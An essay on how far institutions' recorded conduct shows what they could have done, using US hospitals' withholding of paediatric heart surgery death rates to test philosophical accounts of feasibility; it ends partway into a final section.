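# What observed institutional behaviour can establish about feasible alternatives

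## What does it mean to ask what an institution could have done?

A feasibility claim is a claim about what a person or institution could do, not what they actually do. Social scientists and journalists mostly record conduct, such as which firms cut their emissions, which agencies met a deadline, and which states signed a treaty. Lawmakers and forecasters often need to know what those bodies could do, and they usually have to infer it from the record of conduct because they have little other evidence. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood dates the first sustained philosophical work on feasibility to only a few years before his article.

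If a hospital that operates on children's hearts does not publish its death rates, its managers may not want to, they may not have the figures, or a law or contract may forbid them to release what they have. An outsider sees only that the rates are missing in all three cases, and in American federal data different causes can even share a label. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the big public insurance programmes, marks some entries in its hospital tables with the footnote "Results are not available for this reporting period." According to CMS's *HOSPITAL Data Dictionary* (2023), that footnote applies when a hospital chose not to submit data, had no claims data for the measure, or chose to suppress the result.

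Hospitals that publish no figures differ considerably in what they could have done instead. A hospital whose managers prefer not to publish could do so immediately. A hospital that has no figures would first have to hire someone and collect records, which takes time. A hospital under a legal ban could publish only if the law changed or if it broke the law.

Hospital reporting provides real examples. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, the American professional body for heart and chest surgeons, runs a registry to which hospitals send records of their operations, and it lets each hospital decide whether to make its results public. The society's page for one New York hospital, *Hassenfeld Children's Hospital at NYU Langone*, lists it as enrolled in public reporting but without analysis results for January 2022 to December 2025, so the hospital was willing to publish but had no results to show.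 The law can also bar disclosure. The federal health department's *Understanding Patient Safety Confidentiality* explains that US law protects "patient safety work product", which includes information that hospitals create while they report and analyse safety failures.

Asking the hospitals why they did not publish is of limited help in establishing whether they could have. Becker's Hospital Review's 2019 list, *31 hospitals that do not publicly report pediatric heart surgery data*, counted 82 hospitals that published and 31 that did not. Six of the 31 cited a reorganisation or a temporary stop to surgery, and nine planned to start publishing that summer. The other sixteen were grouped under "low volumes, data deficiencies or other", which combines hospitals that could not publish with hospitals that did not want to. Two of the sixteen had confirmed that they disagreed with the society's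 statistical method, which is a reason for not wanting to publish and is unrelated to missing data.

### Did, would and could

One hospital on that list, North Carolina Children's Hospital in Chapel Hill, gave versions of all three explanations, according to *Hope for tiny hearts at NC Children's Hospital, then trouble*, a 2019 New York Times investigation carried by the local broadcaster WRAL. The hospital told the reporters that for part of 2014 and 2015 it had no database coordinator and did not submit its data for analysis. It declined to release figures for July 2017 to June 2018, saying that it had only one surgeon for most of that time and that publication would therefore violate "peer review" protections. It also argued that no existing risk adjustment (the statistical correction for how ill a hospital's patients are) was adequate for its own patients. In April 2019 it released some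 raw counts but withheld the risk-adjusted rates, and the newspaper sued for them.

The article appeared on 30 May 2019, and state investigators arrived the same day, according to UNC Alumni's *Some heart surgeries suspended after report on child deaths*. On 17 June the hospital's parent organisation, UNC Health Care, released the society's analyses. It said that every hospital in the registry may either publish its data or keep them confidential, and called the release "a change in that approach" (UNC Health Care, 2019).

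Three different claims are in play here, and people slide between them.

What the hospital did is a matter of record: before June 2019 it did not publish its risk-adjusted death rates.

A conditional claim describes what an institution would do if conditions changed, for example that it would publish once a newspaper had exposed it and inspectors were in the building. The events of June 2019 are decent evidence for that claim, but poor evidence about which pressure led it to publish, since the lawsuit, the article and the inspection all came close together.

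A third claim is about what the hospital could have done, for example that it could have published in 2018 if its managers had decided to. The best evidence is the hospital's own remark that every participant has the option. The peer-review objection also looks weaker in hindsight, because the analysis released in June covered January 2015 to December 2018, which includes the year the hospital had said it could not disclose. This does not quite refute the objection, because a four-year figure pools the work of several surgeons, while a figure for the disputed year alone would have been close to one surgeon's personal record.

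An institution can be able to do something without being willing to, or the reverse. The Chapel Hill hospital in 2018 probably could have published but did not want to. The New York hospital apparently wants to publish but has no results. Southwood gives a purer example of ability without willingness, in which it is perfectly feasible for Australia to invade Tuvalu but virtually certain that it will not. He also lists inferring "infeasible" from "unlikely" among the common mistakes in judging feasibility.

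Motivation means the aims, incentives and pressures that determine whether an actor makes an attempt. Capability means the skills, resources, information and authority that determine whether the attempt succeeds. A missing database coordinator or a missing legal permission is a gap in capability, while fear of what parents will think of a bad number is a matter of motivation. The two are hard to separate in data.

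### The four parts of a feasibility claim

The question "Could the hospital have published its death rates?" has no yes or no answer until somebody specifies who acts, what they do, by when, and what is held fixed.

Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, reaches much the same list by starting from the truism that an outcome is feasible if it can be brought about, and making it more precise. There must be an agent who can bring it about, either an individual or a group organised well enough to make decisions. The agent must have an available action with a non-zero probability of producing the outcome. The action must also be available within the relevant period, because otherwise almost anything would count as feasible eventually. In symbols, an outcome O is feasible if there is an available action A such that P(O | A) > 0. That test is very easy to pass, and Lawford-Smith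 thinks it is of little use in politics. She prefers to treat feasibility as a matter of degree, measured by how probable the outcome is given the agent's best available action. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, quotes a related test from Gilabert and Lawford-Smith that explicitly includes the context in which the agent acts.

Changing any one of the four changes the answer for the hospital.

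Whether an action was feasible depends on who would have had to take it. The Chapel Hill cardiologists, who refer children for surgery but do not operate, had asked for the death rates for several years. In February 2017 somebody showed them some of the figures, but they left without copies. They could not have published the rates, though the hospital's board could have. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) bars anyone who works with Medicare records under the agency's data agreement from printing a count between 1 and 10. An outside researcher would therefore have to withhold a count of seven deaths, but the agreement does not stop the hospital from counting deaths in its own files. Lawford-Smith separates what is feasible *for* someone from what it is feasible *that* someone do. For example, it may be feasible that Jonathan run ten kilometres only because Stephanie can threaten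 to put dairy in his vegan meals. Similarly, it may have been feasible that the death rates come out, because a newspaper could sue, even if it was not feasible for the cardiologists to release them.

*The action.* The question must specify what the hospital would publish. A hospital can put a raw count of operations and deaths on its own website as soon as it has the figures. The Chapel Hill hospital did so in April 2019 for its new chief surgeon's first nine months, reporting two deaths in 82 operations. The society's public reports require four consecutive years of data, so the new surgeon's record alone could not have appeared there. Southwood warns against judging something infeasible because a more demanding version of it is. His example is a carbon-neutral economy, which people dismiss when they have shown only that it is infeasible without higher petrol prices. The hospital's complaint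 about risk adjustment involves the same mistake. If the complaint was right, the hospital could not publish a perfectly fair death rate, but it could still publish a death rate with the complaint printed next to it.

Whether an institution could have done something depends on the time in question. The hospital had nobody to prepare the data in 2015, so it could not have published that year's results then. But it could have hired someone, and it seems to have filled at least part of the gap later, since the analysis it released in 2019 begins in January 2015. Lawford-Smith gives the parallel example that she cannot speak Portuguese now but could later, because she can enrol in a class. Brennan and Sayre-McCord point out in *Do Normative Facts Matter . . . To What Is Feasible?* that an agent has to treat its own earlier choices as fixed when it chooses. A hospital that neglects its records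 in one year has fewer alternatives the next, so "it could not have published" may be true without being much of an excuse.

Any claim about what an institution could have done holds some conditions fixed, such as the law, the budget, the registry's rules or the behaviour of other people. Fierce Healthcare reports that when Consumer Reports asked hospitals why they kept their heart surgery results private, Kansas Heart Hospital in Wichita blamed the cost of belonging to the surgeons' society, which can reach several thousand dollars a year. The hospital could not join if every line of this year's budget were fixed, but it could if its managers were able to move a few thousand dollars from one line to another. Brennan and Sayre-McCord draw the same contrast on a larger scale, between what total resources would allow and the smaller range that remains given what other people are willing to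 do. Other people's willingness is therefore often one of the conditions. For a head of surgery who wants to publish, a board's refusal is an obstacle like any other. Philosophers disagree about whether that refusal also makes publication infeasible for the board itself.

Once all four blanks are filled in, they define an actor's feasible set, which is all the actions or outcomes open to it in the stated situation. For the Chapel Hill board in early 2018, the set probably included publishing past analyses, publishing raw counts, showing the figures to its own cardiologists and keeping quiet. Hamlin stresses that an actor may be able to do each of several things but not all of them, so the set is more than a list of things that are each possible. For example, a hospital with money for one new post can hire a database coordinator or another intensive-care nurse, but not both.

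### Three inferences from conduct

The evidence about a feasible set consists of precedents, recorded cases in which some actor did the thing in question or something close to it, because nobody observes the set directly. Each precedent happened under some oversight regime, meaning the rules, inspection powers and penalties under which an actor works. Purely voluntary arrangements also count as regimes. For example, Shahian, Edwards and colleagues (2011) note in *Public reporting of cardiac surgery performance* that report cards on heart surgery were historically mandatory, until the surgeons' society began its voluntary scheme.

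Arguments that go from precedents to feasible sets mostly rely on one of three inferences:

- It was done, so it can be done.
- It has never been done, so it cannot be done.
- It was done under these rules, so it can be done under others.

When an industry calls a proposed duty impossible, lawmakers usually answer that it has been done, so it can be done. For example, they infer that because 82 hospitals publish their death rates, the other 31 can too. If the inference is right, the industry's objection fails. But if it is wrong for some of the 31, perhaps because they operate on too few children to produce a meaningful rate, the law would require something they cannot do. Lawford-Smith takes it as obvious, in a footnote, that whatever is actual is feasible. Even if that is true for the hospital that did it, it does not follow that another hospital could do the same in another year. For a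 forecaster, a precedent also rules out a probability of zero without establishing what the probability is.

The opposite mistake is to infer that an institution cannot do something because it never has. Southwood observes that people use judgements of infeasibility to decide which options to consider. A lawmaker who makes this mistake will not find out, because nobody tries the option. Brennan and Sayre-McCord discuss an example. The philosopher John Broome took the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit as evidence that governments are very unwilling to impose sacrifices on their people. He advised aiming first at a climate policy that requires none, although he thought a policy with some sacrifice would be more just. Brennan and Sayre-McCord reply that governments do impose sacrifices under some circumstances, and that the greater justice of the second policy might itself win support for it. A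 forecaster who makes the same inference gives an event a probability near zero because there are no past cases of it. When the society opened its registry of children's heart surgery to public view in 2015, 25 hospitals took part, according to Newswise's *Heart surgery outcomes for pediatric and congenital patients now online*. Anyone who had inferred from the earlier absence of such reports that hospitals could not publish them would have been wrong about those 25, and about the 82 taking part four years later.

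Lawmakers rely most on inferring what institutions would do under one set of rules from what they did under another, since a new law creates conditions that the record does not contain. Forecasters need the same inference to estimate what would happen if such a law passed. The University of Kentucky sued a local reporter to keep the death rates of its children's heart surgery programme private, then published them after a CNN report, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *University of Kentucky Resolves Suit Over Withheld Data*. Its earlier silence was a poor guide to what it could do under pressure. Adult heart surgery suggests the same on a much larger scale. *The Society of Thoracic Surgeons Adult Cardiac Surgery Database* (2025) reports that the society's adult registry covers more than 97% of heart operations in the United States, so most hospitals that keep their results from the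 public already submit the underlying records. A law requiring publication might therefore be easy to obey, but those hospitals compiled their records under a scheme that let them keep the results private, and a surgeon who knows that every death will appear in a public table may start to turn away the sickest children.

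## Does unwillingness make an action infeasible?

Whether the Chapel Hill board could feasibly have published its death rates in early 2018 depends on how much a board's reluctance counts against feasibility, and philosophers disagree about that.

On the simplest view, an action is feasible for an actor at a given time if and only if the actor is sufficiently likely to do it then. In *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, Southwood finds this simple probability account in work by de Wispelaere and Noguera on basic income and by Carens on immigration. If this account is right, a board that is almost certain to vote against publishing cannot feasibly publish, whatever its reasons.

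Most later writers start from a counterexample by the political philosopher David Estlund. Dancing like a chicken in front of your boss is easy, since you only have to put your hands under your arms and jerk your head forward. But you will almost certainly never do it. As Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, points out, how easily you would succeed at something is a different matter from how likely you are to attempt it. For an action that nobody does by accident, the two combine like this:

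P(done) = P(tried) × P(done if tried)

The chance that someone tries the chicken dance might be one in ten thousand, and the chance that they succeed if they try might be close to one. Motivation mostly affects the chance of trying, while capability mostly affects the chance of success after that. The simple account uses only the product of the two probabilities.

The usual reason for rejecting the simple account is moral. Many philosophers hold that people are obliged to do only what is feasible, so if unwillingness made an action infeasible, people could escape an obligation by being unwilling to meet it. This worry matters much more to someone assigning blame than to a forecaster.

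### Success if the actor tried

Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, keep only the second factor and define feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". On this definition, a lazy father who will almost certainly stay in bed on Saturday and miss his daughter's hockey game could still feasibly go, because he would get there if he tried. Brain surgery is not feasible for somebody without medical training, who would almost certainly fail however hard he tried. Estlund's version adds the condition that the person does not give up, so an abandoned attempt is weak evidence that an action is infeasible.

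Unwillingness makes no difference to either of Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's two feasibility tests, which Stemplowska (2016) sets out in *Feasibility*. The binary test rules out an action only if it conflicts with a hard constraint, such as a law of nature, that nobody could overcome. The scalar test ranks the remaining actions by how likely success is if the actor tries, taking soft constraints such as money and institutions as they are.

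Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, objects that people ordinarily use "feasible" in a stricter sense than the binary test does. When Nigeria's president Goodluck Jonathan said that it was not feasible to start an African free trade area in 2017, he did not mean that the laws of nature ruled it out.

A harder problem for the conditional account is that some people cannot bring themselves to try. Southwood imagines that the swimmer Michael Phelps has such a severe phobia of jellyfish that he cannot enter the water to save somebody drowning among harmless ones. Phelps would easily succeed if he tried, so the rescue is feasible under this account, but many people think that is wrong. Southwood helped write the original definition but now rejects it.

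Stemplowska deals with the phobia by counting an action as feasible if some incentive would make the person likely to do it successfully. For simplicity, she takes "likely" to mean at least 50%. If a large enough prize would get you to dance for your boss, you are merely unwilling and the dance is feasible. If no prize or threat would get Phelps into the water, he is unable to try, and the rescue is infeasible.

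The incentive only has to be conceivable, and she would even count immortality. She defends this with the philosopher G. A. Cohen's distinction between difficulty and cost. Taking a friend from Oxford to Heathrow by bicycle would be difficult for her, but not costly if she liked the friend. Kissing a frog would be easy but costly, because it would disgust her. She thinks feasibility should depend on difficulty rather than cost. A firm that calls a safeguard infeasible only because it would reduce profits is therefore describing a cost. The firm could adopt the safeguard, since it would do so for a large enough reward.

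People who refuse on principle complicate the test. Presumably no reward would get you to commit murder, yet murder may still be feasible for you. Stemplowska therefore also counts an action as feasible if an incentive would have worked had you not thought the action wrong. Southwood asks why the test should ignore a moral belief but not a phobia. He doubts that anyone can draw that line without first deciding which actions should pass the test. In a later paper, *The incentives account of feasibility* (2020), Stemplowska keeps the basic idea and argues that Estlund's version counts too many actions as feasible.

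### Resources and decisions

Wiens bases his model on the production possibility frontier, which in economics marks the limit of what an economy can make with its labour, capital and materials. He adds technology, institutional capacity and motivation to the inputs. A state of affairs is feasible only if people can develop the resources needed to bring it about from those they have now. They can convert some resources into others, for example by using money and staff time to make people more willing to act.

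All the inputs must also be available together. In his example, a reform needs 12 units of institutional capacity, 20 of motivation, 5 of technology and $15 million. Showing that someone can supply each input separately does not show that anyone can supply all four together, because getting more of one may use up another. The same applies to joint feasibility, which is whether one actor can do several things together.

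Wiens's view of unwillingness is less clear. In a footnote he says he means to exclude only options that people are incapable of choosing, which would leave the chicken dance feasible. But he also discusses a former Indian civil servant who called it infeasible for India to go beyond voluntary cuts in greenhouse gases. Wiens reads the government's reluctance to give up growth as a feasibility constraint, and he treats this as an ordinary and proper use of "infeasible". He seems to merge reluctance with incapacity, which the other accounts take care to separate. His condition is also only necessary for feasibility, so it can show that an option is infeasible but not that it is feasible.

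Southwood defines feasibility by its use in choosing which options to consider. For him, an action is feasible if it is fitting to deliberate about, and deliberation aims to settle what one will do by deciding. Southwood will almost certainly never read the complete works of the novelist Alain Robbe-Grillet, because a reliable friend has told him he would find them dull. It might be silly for him to deliberate about reading them, but he could read them if he decided to, so reading them is feasible for him. The rescue, however, is infeasible for Phelps if he cannot decide to attempt it.

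Southwood concedes that his account is in one sense empty, because it does not identify feasibility with any particular probability, possibility or disposition. He replies that it still excludes some things, including actions that nobody can decide to do and successes that would be flukes. But an investigator may find the account more useful for understanding a feasibility claim than for checking it against evidence.

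### Does the answer depend on the purpose?

Carey thinks these accounts are compatible because they serve different purposes. Southwood's helps people decide which options to deliberate about. Estlund's and Stemplowska's help to allocate blame, so under either one a mere lack of motivation is no excuse. People choosing a strategy or allocating resources need predictions, and Carey brings back the simple probability account for that purpose. He also finds a comparative function in Wiens's work, where calling a proposal feasible means that it sufficiently resembles something that succeeded elsewhere.

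His main example concerns activists who want to abolish capital punishment. Suppose arguments about human dignity will not persuade enough voters, but arguments about the expense of executions will. The activists would be irresponsible to ignore this, even though the voters could respond to the argument from dignity and may deserve blame if they do not.

The example supports Carey less than he needs, because one kind of feasibility is enough to explain it. As he says himself, voting for the right reasons is feasible for the voters, while making them do so is infeasible for the activists. The conditional account already implies both claims once we specify the agent, because if they tried, the voters would succeed and the activists would probably fail.

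Prediction is harder to account for when nobody is trying to change the unwilling party's mind and a forecaster only has to say whether it will act. Carey also mentions people who expect their own resolve to weaken and have to plan for it. In these cases it matters how likely the party is to try, and neither Estlund nor Stemplowska tells us that. But one could call that likelihood a probability and keep the word "feasible" for something else. Carey replies that people would still have to tell the different functions apart, and that the word doesn't obviously fit any one of them best. Both of Carey's points seem right, but they suggest that his distinctions matter more than the label. "Unlikely" is the safer word for a forecaster, since a reader who sees "infeasible" may conclude that nobody could have acted.

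Carey's argument about blame is stronger. Southwood denies that feasibility tracks blame, because we criticise people for failing to do things they made infeasible for themselves. Brennan and Southwood discuss a man who promises to meet somebody at six but goes to a five o'clock film at a cinema 65 minutes away. Carey answers that we blame such a person because he could have acted properly at an earlier time.

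The comparative function is the least convincing of the four. A similar success elsewhere is evidence that a proposal is feasible, but it is hard to see why it should also count as a separate kind of feasibility.

### Why organisations are harder

Brennan and Southwood treat governments and corporations as agents in a deliberately thin sense. But a person can usually try to do something just by deciding to, whereas an organisation tries only if enough of its members act, and each member has to treat the others' willingness as fixed.

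Stemplowska shows what goes wrong if one ignores this. Suppose the plan is for everyone on earth who can touch their nose to do so next Tuesday. They would probably succeed if they all tried, so on the conditional account the plan is highly feasible, even more so than a football team's plan to score a goal, which may fail however hard the players try. A planner who ranked policies this way would pursue world peace by relying on everyone to be kind rather than by reforming the UN's peacekeeping force.

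The nose-touchers have no way to decide together or even to find out what they are supposed to do. Stemplowska's account of group action therefore has two conditions. First, there must be a set of incentives, one for each person the action needs, that would make them all likely to play their parts. Second, each person must be able to know how to carry out the action, or at least that her part is needed, without learning it from the incentive offer.

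She applies this to Estlund's case of a patient who will die unless Slice operates and Patch stitches the wound. Surgery without stitching would make the death agonising. Each is going golfing whatever the other does. Stemplowska adds that they cannot communicate and that each has good reason to expect the other to be absent. She concludes that they cannot feasibly save the patient, although both have the skill. To make this less surprising, she compares them to two people in separate rooms who can save a life only if both press the same one of 1,000 buttons.

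The comparison is imperfect because the two people with the buttons presumably want to save the life and lack only information, which a phone call would give them, whereas Slice and Patch would have gone golfing anyway. Her verdict may be right about each surgeon separately, but it also implies that two people can make an action infeasible by both being unwilling to do it.

### A board without a majority

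Suppose a hospital's nine-member board will vote on Friday whether to suspend heart surgery on infants until outside surgeons have reviewed every recent death. The suspension would cost $4 million in lost income, which the hospital can cover from its reserves. The motion needs five votes. Three directors support it, two are undecided but lean against it, and four firmly oppose it. Say the motion has a 2% chance of passing and, if it passes, the staff have a 95% chance of carrying out the suspension properly.

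On the simple account the suspension is infeasible, because its overall chance is about 1.9%.

The conditional account gives different answers depending on who does the trying. If the board tries by passing the motion, the chance of success is 95% and the suspension is feasible. If only the three supporters try, by arguing for it on Friday, the chance is about 2% and it is infeasible for them. People easily switch between these two agents when they say that "the hospital" could have acted. Brennan and Southwood warn of a similar switch with "we", when a speaker has in mind a few members who could not do it alone.

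The suspension easily passes Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's binary test. With the board as the agent, their scalar test ranks the suspension above a new records system that all nine directors want but that the staff have only a 60% chance of getting to work. Anyone deciding which of the two to count on would rank the records system higher.

Stemplowska asks whether there are incentives that would bring in two more votes. If the wavering directors would vote for the suspension once the hospital's insurer threatened to withdraw its cover, the suspension is feasible, even if no insurer has made such a threat. The directors know from the agenda what they are voting on. But suppose each wavering director thinks a fourth vote would be pointless, doesn't know that the other is wavering, and has no chance to ask before the ballot. The suspension might then be infeasible on Friday, and an informal count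 of votes beforehand could make it feasible.

Wiens would consider the money, the staff, the voting rules and the directors' motivation together. The money is available, but whether the votes are available on Friday depends on whether mere reluctance counts as a shortage of motivation, which his paper leaves unclear. With a year, the supporters could use time and goodwill to persuade the directors, although they might then have less of both for a dispute over nurses' pay.

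On Southwood's account, the suspension is feasible for the board because it has the authority to decide and a procedure for doing so. He makes an exception for groups whose disagreement is intractable, since deliberation could not lead them to a joint decision, but he adds that many disagreements only seem intractable. With two directors wavering, the board's disagreement is probably not intractable. If the chair called the suspension infeasible because the hospital's rules require a balanced budget, Southwood would take this to mean that the board cannot suspend surgery while obeying those rules. The board might still be able to suspend it by breaking or changing them.

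Carey would let a forecaster use the 2% and let an inquiry into a later death ask who could have voted differently. The inquiry would find that each opponent has an excuse. Voting for the suspension was feasible for every one of them, but the motion had three votes and needed five, so none could have carried it by switching alone. Southwood makes the general point that even if every member can do her part, that doesn't settle whether the members can work together.

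### What each account makes relevant

The record of conduct matters in different ways depending on the account.

On the simple account, an investigator should look at how these directors have voted before and how often similar boards have adopted similar measures. A long run of refusals is strong evidence that the suspension is infeasible. On the conditional account, the same refusals are very little evidence, because a board that voted no never tested whether its staff could carry out the suspension. The investigator should instead look at what happened at hospitals that voted for one. Those results may overstate how feasible a suspension is elsewhere, since the hospitals that tried may have been the ones best able to succeed.

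On Stemplowska's account, it matters how an institution behaved when the stakes changed. The Chapel Hill hospital changed course under pressure in June 2019. If it had the same data and legal authority in 2018, this suggests that some incentive was enough and that its earlier refusal was mere unwillingness. An institution's failure to respond to pressure is much weaker evidence that an action was infeasible. If a fine doesn't change a board's decision, a larger fine or some other pressure might still have worked, and nobody can try every conceivable incentive.

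An investigator applying Wiens's account would need to know the hospital's reserves, staffing, voting rules and other commitments over the same period. Wiens doubts that anyone can estimate the frontier with confidence, especially beyond the medium term. For Southwood's account, the minutes may be more useful than the budget, because they can show whether the board had authority over the matter and whether any director ever changed position after a discussion.

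The choice of account matters when an industry tells a legislature that a safeguard is infeasible because no board has ever voted for it. The absence of such votes is evidence about how often boards try to adopt the safeguard under the present rules. A law with penalties is meant to make them try more often, so the legislature mainly needs to know how likely they would be to succeed if they tried.

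## Does the fact that something was done show that it was feasible?

Legislators who want to know whether an institution would succeed if it tried usually look for one that has already succeeded. In *"Actual" Does Not Imply "Feasible"* (2016), Southwood and Wiens examine the general form of this reasoning, which they call the Appeal to History. The argument is that many things that once seemed infeasible have since happened, so things that seem infeasible today may also be feasible.

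The philosopher Thomas Pogge uses a past success to defend a fundamental change in international trade. In 1787, 11,000 people in Manchester signed a petition against slavery, and Pogge argues that if they could stop their country's crime, the citizens of a depressed American steel town can do the same today. Lawford-Smith points out that people could once have asked whether it was feasible to free the slaves or give women equal rights, and that we know it was because both have happened. She thinks we can only make educated guesses about factory farming, nuclear disarmament and greenhouse gases. At a G8 meeting in April 2013, William Hague, then Britain's foreign secretary, called on governments to eradicate sexual violence in war, saying that people had thought it impossible to end the slave trade and, more recently, to adopt an arms trade treaty.

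Southwood and Wiens reconstruct the argument in five steps:

1. Some things that seemed obviously infeasible, such as eradicating the slave trade, actually happened.
2. If something actually happened, it was feasible in the circumstances beforehand.
3. So it was feasible to eradicate the slave trade.
4. If changes that large were feasible then, reforms such as an overhaul of unfair trade practices may well be feasible now.
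5. So those reforms may well be feasible now.

Southwood and Wiens argue against the claim that whatever happened was feasible beforehand, rather than the inference from past to present feasibility. The inference looks like the weak point, since abolishing the slave trade may have little in common with reforming tariffs. Most people would accept the claim without argument, and the philosopher Juha Räikkä calls it trivial that "whatever actually happened must have fallen within the feasible set".

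### Flukes

One objection is that an outcome is feasible in given circumstances only if it would not be a fluke in those circumstances. Some things that have happened were flukes, given the circumstances beforehand, so they were not feasible.

Southwood and Wiens call an outcome "counterfactually fluky" if it would be a fluke were it to happen, whether or not it ever does. Given a description of the circumstances, an outcome is fluky if it fails to occur in a high enough proportion of the ways things could go that fit the description, though they don't give a number. In one of their examples, a mining company needs $10 billion by early next week, and its chief executive suggests that the board buy a lottery ticket. The ticket might win, but if the draw went even slightly differently, the company would go bankrupt. Its survival would be a fluke even if the laws of physics had already determined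 the winning number, because the test concerns what would happen if small details were different. Whether an outcome is fluky can also change over time. If the company had had several reasonable ways to raise the money a year earlier, its survival would not have been a fluke then.

Southwood and Wiens's main real-life example is Flight Sergeant Nicholas Alkemade, the rear gunner of a British bomber. On the night of 24 March 1944, after a raid on Berlin, a German fighter set the plane on fire and the flames ruined his parachute. He jumped anyway, fell about 18,000 feet into pine trees and snow, and sprained his leg. He did survive, but it would be strange to say that his survival had been feasible. He was also trying to survive, which matters because feasibility only applies to things people act to bring about. They contrast him with Ann Hodges, who was napping on her couch in Alabama in 1954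 when a meteorite hit her, so it makes no sense to ask whether her being hit was feasible.

One could object that Alkemade's survival was no fluke, because if we knew the position of every branch and snowdrift, we would see that he was bound to survive. Southwood and Wiens accept that a detailed enough description makes any fluke disappear, but reply that it also hides the important fact that his survival depended on those details. For historical cases, they would use the description of the circumstances that historians tend to agree on. This seems right, but it means we can't tell whether a political change was a fluke without knowing a fair amount of history.

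Southwood and Wiens do not define feasibility, so they need another way to show that it excludes flukes. They argue that anyone who uses the Appeal to History must accept that it does. The Appeal works only if many people in the past believed that abolition was infeasible, and only if the feasibility of today's reforms is a serious question, since otherwise there would be no objection to answer. Neither condition would hold if "feasible" just meant possible under the laws of logic and nature. Hardly anyone in the eighteenth century thought that abolition would break those laws, and in this sense it would be feasible for an Australian prime minister to turn the country into a Marxist utopia. They make the same complaint about Lawford-Smith's test that P(O | A) > 0, which the lottery ticket passes. Lawford-Smith (2011) had herself noted that formal possibility would make even anarchist and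 communist proposals feasible.

Southwood and Wiens argue that this view need not discourage ambitious reform, because people may be obliged to try something even when they are not obliged to succeed, success being infeasible. Alkemade had no duty to survive, but his family could arguably have complained if he had stayed in the burning plane, since he had almost nothing to lose by jumping. A reform with a tiny chance of success can likewise be worth attempting if the benefits would be large and failure would do little harm.

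### The golfer who sinks the putt

The philosopher J. L. Austin took the opposite view about ability. If a golfer sinks a difficult putt, Austin thought, it follows in ordinary English that he was able to sink it. Southwood and Wiens mention the example in a footnote and conclude only that ordinary usage does not settle the matter.

The nearest thing to a reply to them comes from philosophers who study ability rather than politics. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, defends the principle that success entails ability. He imagines Susie, a small child who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. If ability required control, we could be certain that she is unable to hit the bullseye on her next throw, because we know she has no control over where the dart lands. But when asked how likely it is that she will be able to hit it, people naturally answer 0.1%, the chance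 that she will hit it. This is suggestive, though his evidence for what people would say is his own intuition and some informal polling.

The philosopher Anthony Kenny gives a well-known case on the other side. Alice is about to draw a card from a shuffled deck, face down. It seems false that she can draw a red card and equally false that she can draw a black one, since she has no control over the colour. Yet she will certainly draw one or the other, and if she is trying for both, the principle implies that she is able to draw whichever colour she draws.

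Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, suggests that timing explains the conflict. Once somebody has sunk a putt or surfed a wave, we have to admit that they were able to. Before the attempt, "I can surf that wave" is a much stronger claim, because it means that surfing it is within my control. In *Does Success Entail Ability?* (2021), Boylan accepts that past success shows past ability but argues that the general principle has counterexamples. If his account is correct, both sides are partly right. A lawmaker can grant that a hospital that met a target was able to meet it, but this doesn't establish what the hospital can do next year.

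Mandelkern's paper also points to a gap in Southwood and Wiens's argument. They claim that no account of feasibility can both allow flukes and fit the assumptions behind the Appeal to History. But Mandelkern discusses a simple conditional analysis, on which Susie is able to hit the bullseye if the sentence "If Susie tries, she will hit it" is true. On the usual logic of conditionals, that sentence is true whenever she tries and hits it, even by luck, so the analysis allows flukes. It also seems to fit the Appeal, because people in the 1780s could easily have believed that an attempt to abolish the slave trade would fail, and whether a reform would succeed if we tried it is a serious question today. Estlund's version does not allow flukes, because it requires that a person would *tend* to succeed. As Carey notes, it gives the right answer about a blindfolded player who happens to hit a bullseye.

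If flukes count as feasible, then abolition was feasible, but "feasible" is now such a weak word that abolition gives little reason to expect anything about trade reform. The Appeal still fails, but at the step from past to present instead of the step from actual to feasible.

The dispute concerns specific abilities, such as hitting the bullseye at 3 pm today. Lawmakers and forecasters nearly always want to know about general abilities, so the dispute matters less to policy than it first seems. Mandelkern thinks everyone will agree that doing something once doesn't show that you can do it in general.

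### How much one success proves

The fact that something was done can be good evidence that it was feasible without proving it, because attempts at feasible things succeed more often than attempts at infeasible ones, which succeed only by fluke. Southwood and Wiens therefore go further than their argument allows when they call the fact that something happened "simply irrelevant" to whether it was feasible.

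Suppose a new way of preventing infections after surgery works in either 60% of the hospitals that try it or only 1%, and the two possibilities seem equally likely. If one hospital tries it and succeeds, the odds in favour of the higher rate rise from even to 60 to 1. But suppose 100 hospitals tried it and a ministry hears only that at least one succeeded. Even if the method works in only 1% of hospitals, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 would succeed, so the odds rise only to about 1.6 to 1. The ministry therefore needs to know how many hospitals tried the method.

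The same problem affects targets. If 100 hospitals each perform 50 operations a year and every operation carries a 5% risk of death, about eight of them will have no deaths in a given year. A regulator who sees those eight might conclude that zero deaths is feasible for everyone, although all 100 hospitals are equally good. Any rule that sets its standard by the best performer has to account for results that are due to chance.

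The opposite error is to assume that a success was a fluke because nobody expected it. Kirley (2022) points out that a success can surprise people without depending on luck. The Manchester petitioners' opponents may have been surprised by abolition simply because they had misjudged public opinion.

### Counting the failures

An anonymous referee suggested to Southwood and Wiens a weaker version of the Appeal, which avoids their objection by dropping the claim that everything that happened was feasible. In this version, the optimist claims only that people have often achieved moral goals that seemed infeasible, and that this record makes it reasonable to put resources into goals like ending global poverty.

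"Often" needs a reference class, meaning the set of past cases from which the frequency is calculated. If the class contains only goals that people achieved, the success rate is trivially 100%. The class therefore has to include failures, which Southwood and Wiens think nobody can count. It is unclear what counts as a single attempt, since a campaign to abolish slavery might be one attempt or dozens of petitions and bills. It is also unclear which goals to include, because people in the past sincerely held moral goals that we now find repugnant, such as keeping women subordinate. Many failed attempts left no record, and decisions not to try are even less likely to have left one. If historians can list 20 successes, the success rate is 50% if there were 40 attempts and 1% if there were 2,000.

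This is a convincing objection to any statistic about moral goals throughout history. It is weaker against statistics about narrow classes of cases with good records. A parliament keeps a record of the bills it rejects, and the 2019 list of children's heart surgery programmes covered both the hospitals that published their results and those that did not. A forecaster can calculate a frequency from records like these, although she still has to decide whether the new case belongs in the class.

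### Comparing causes

Southwood and Wiens think that history can teach us a lot about feasibility, but only if we look at how a change came about. They ask for three analyses:

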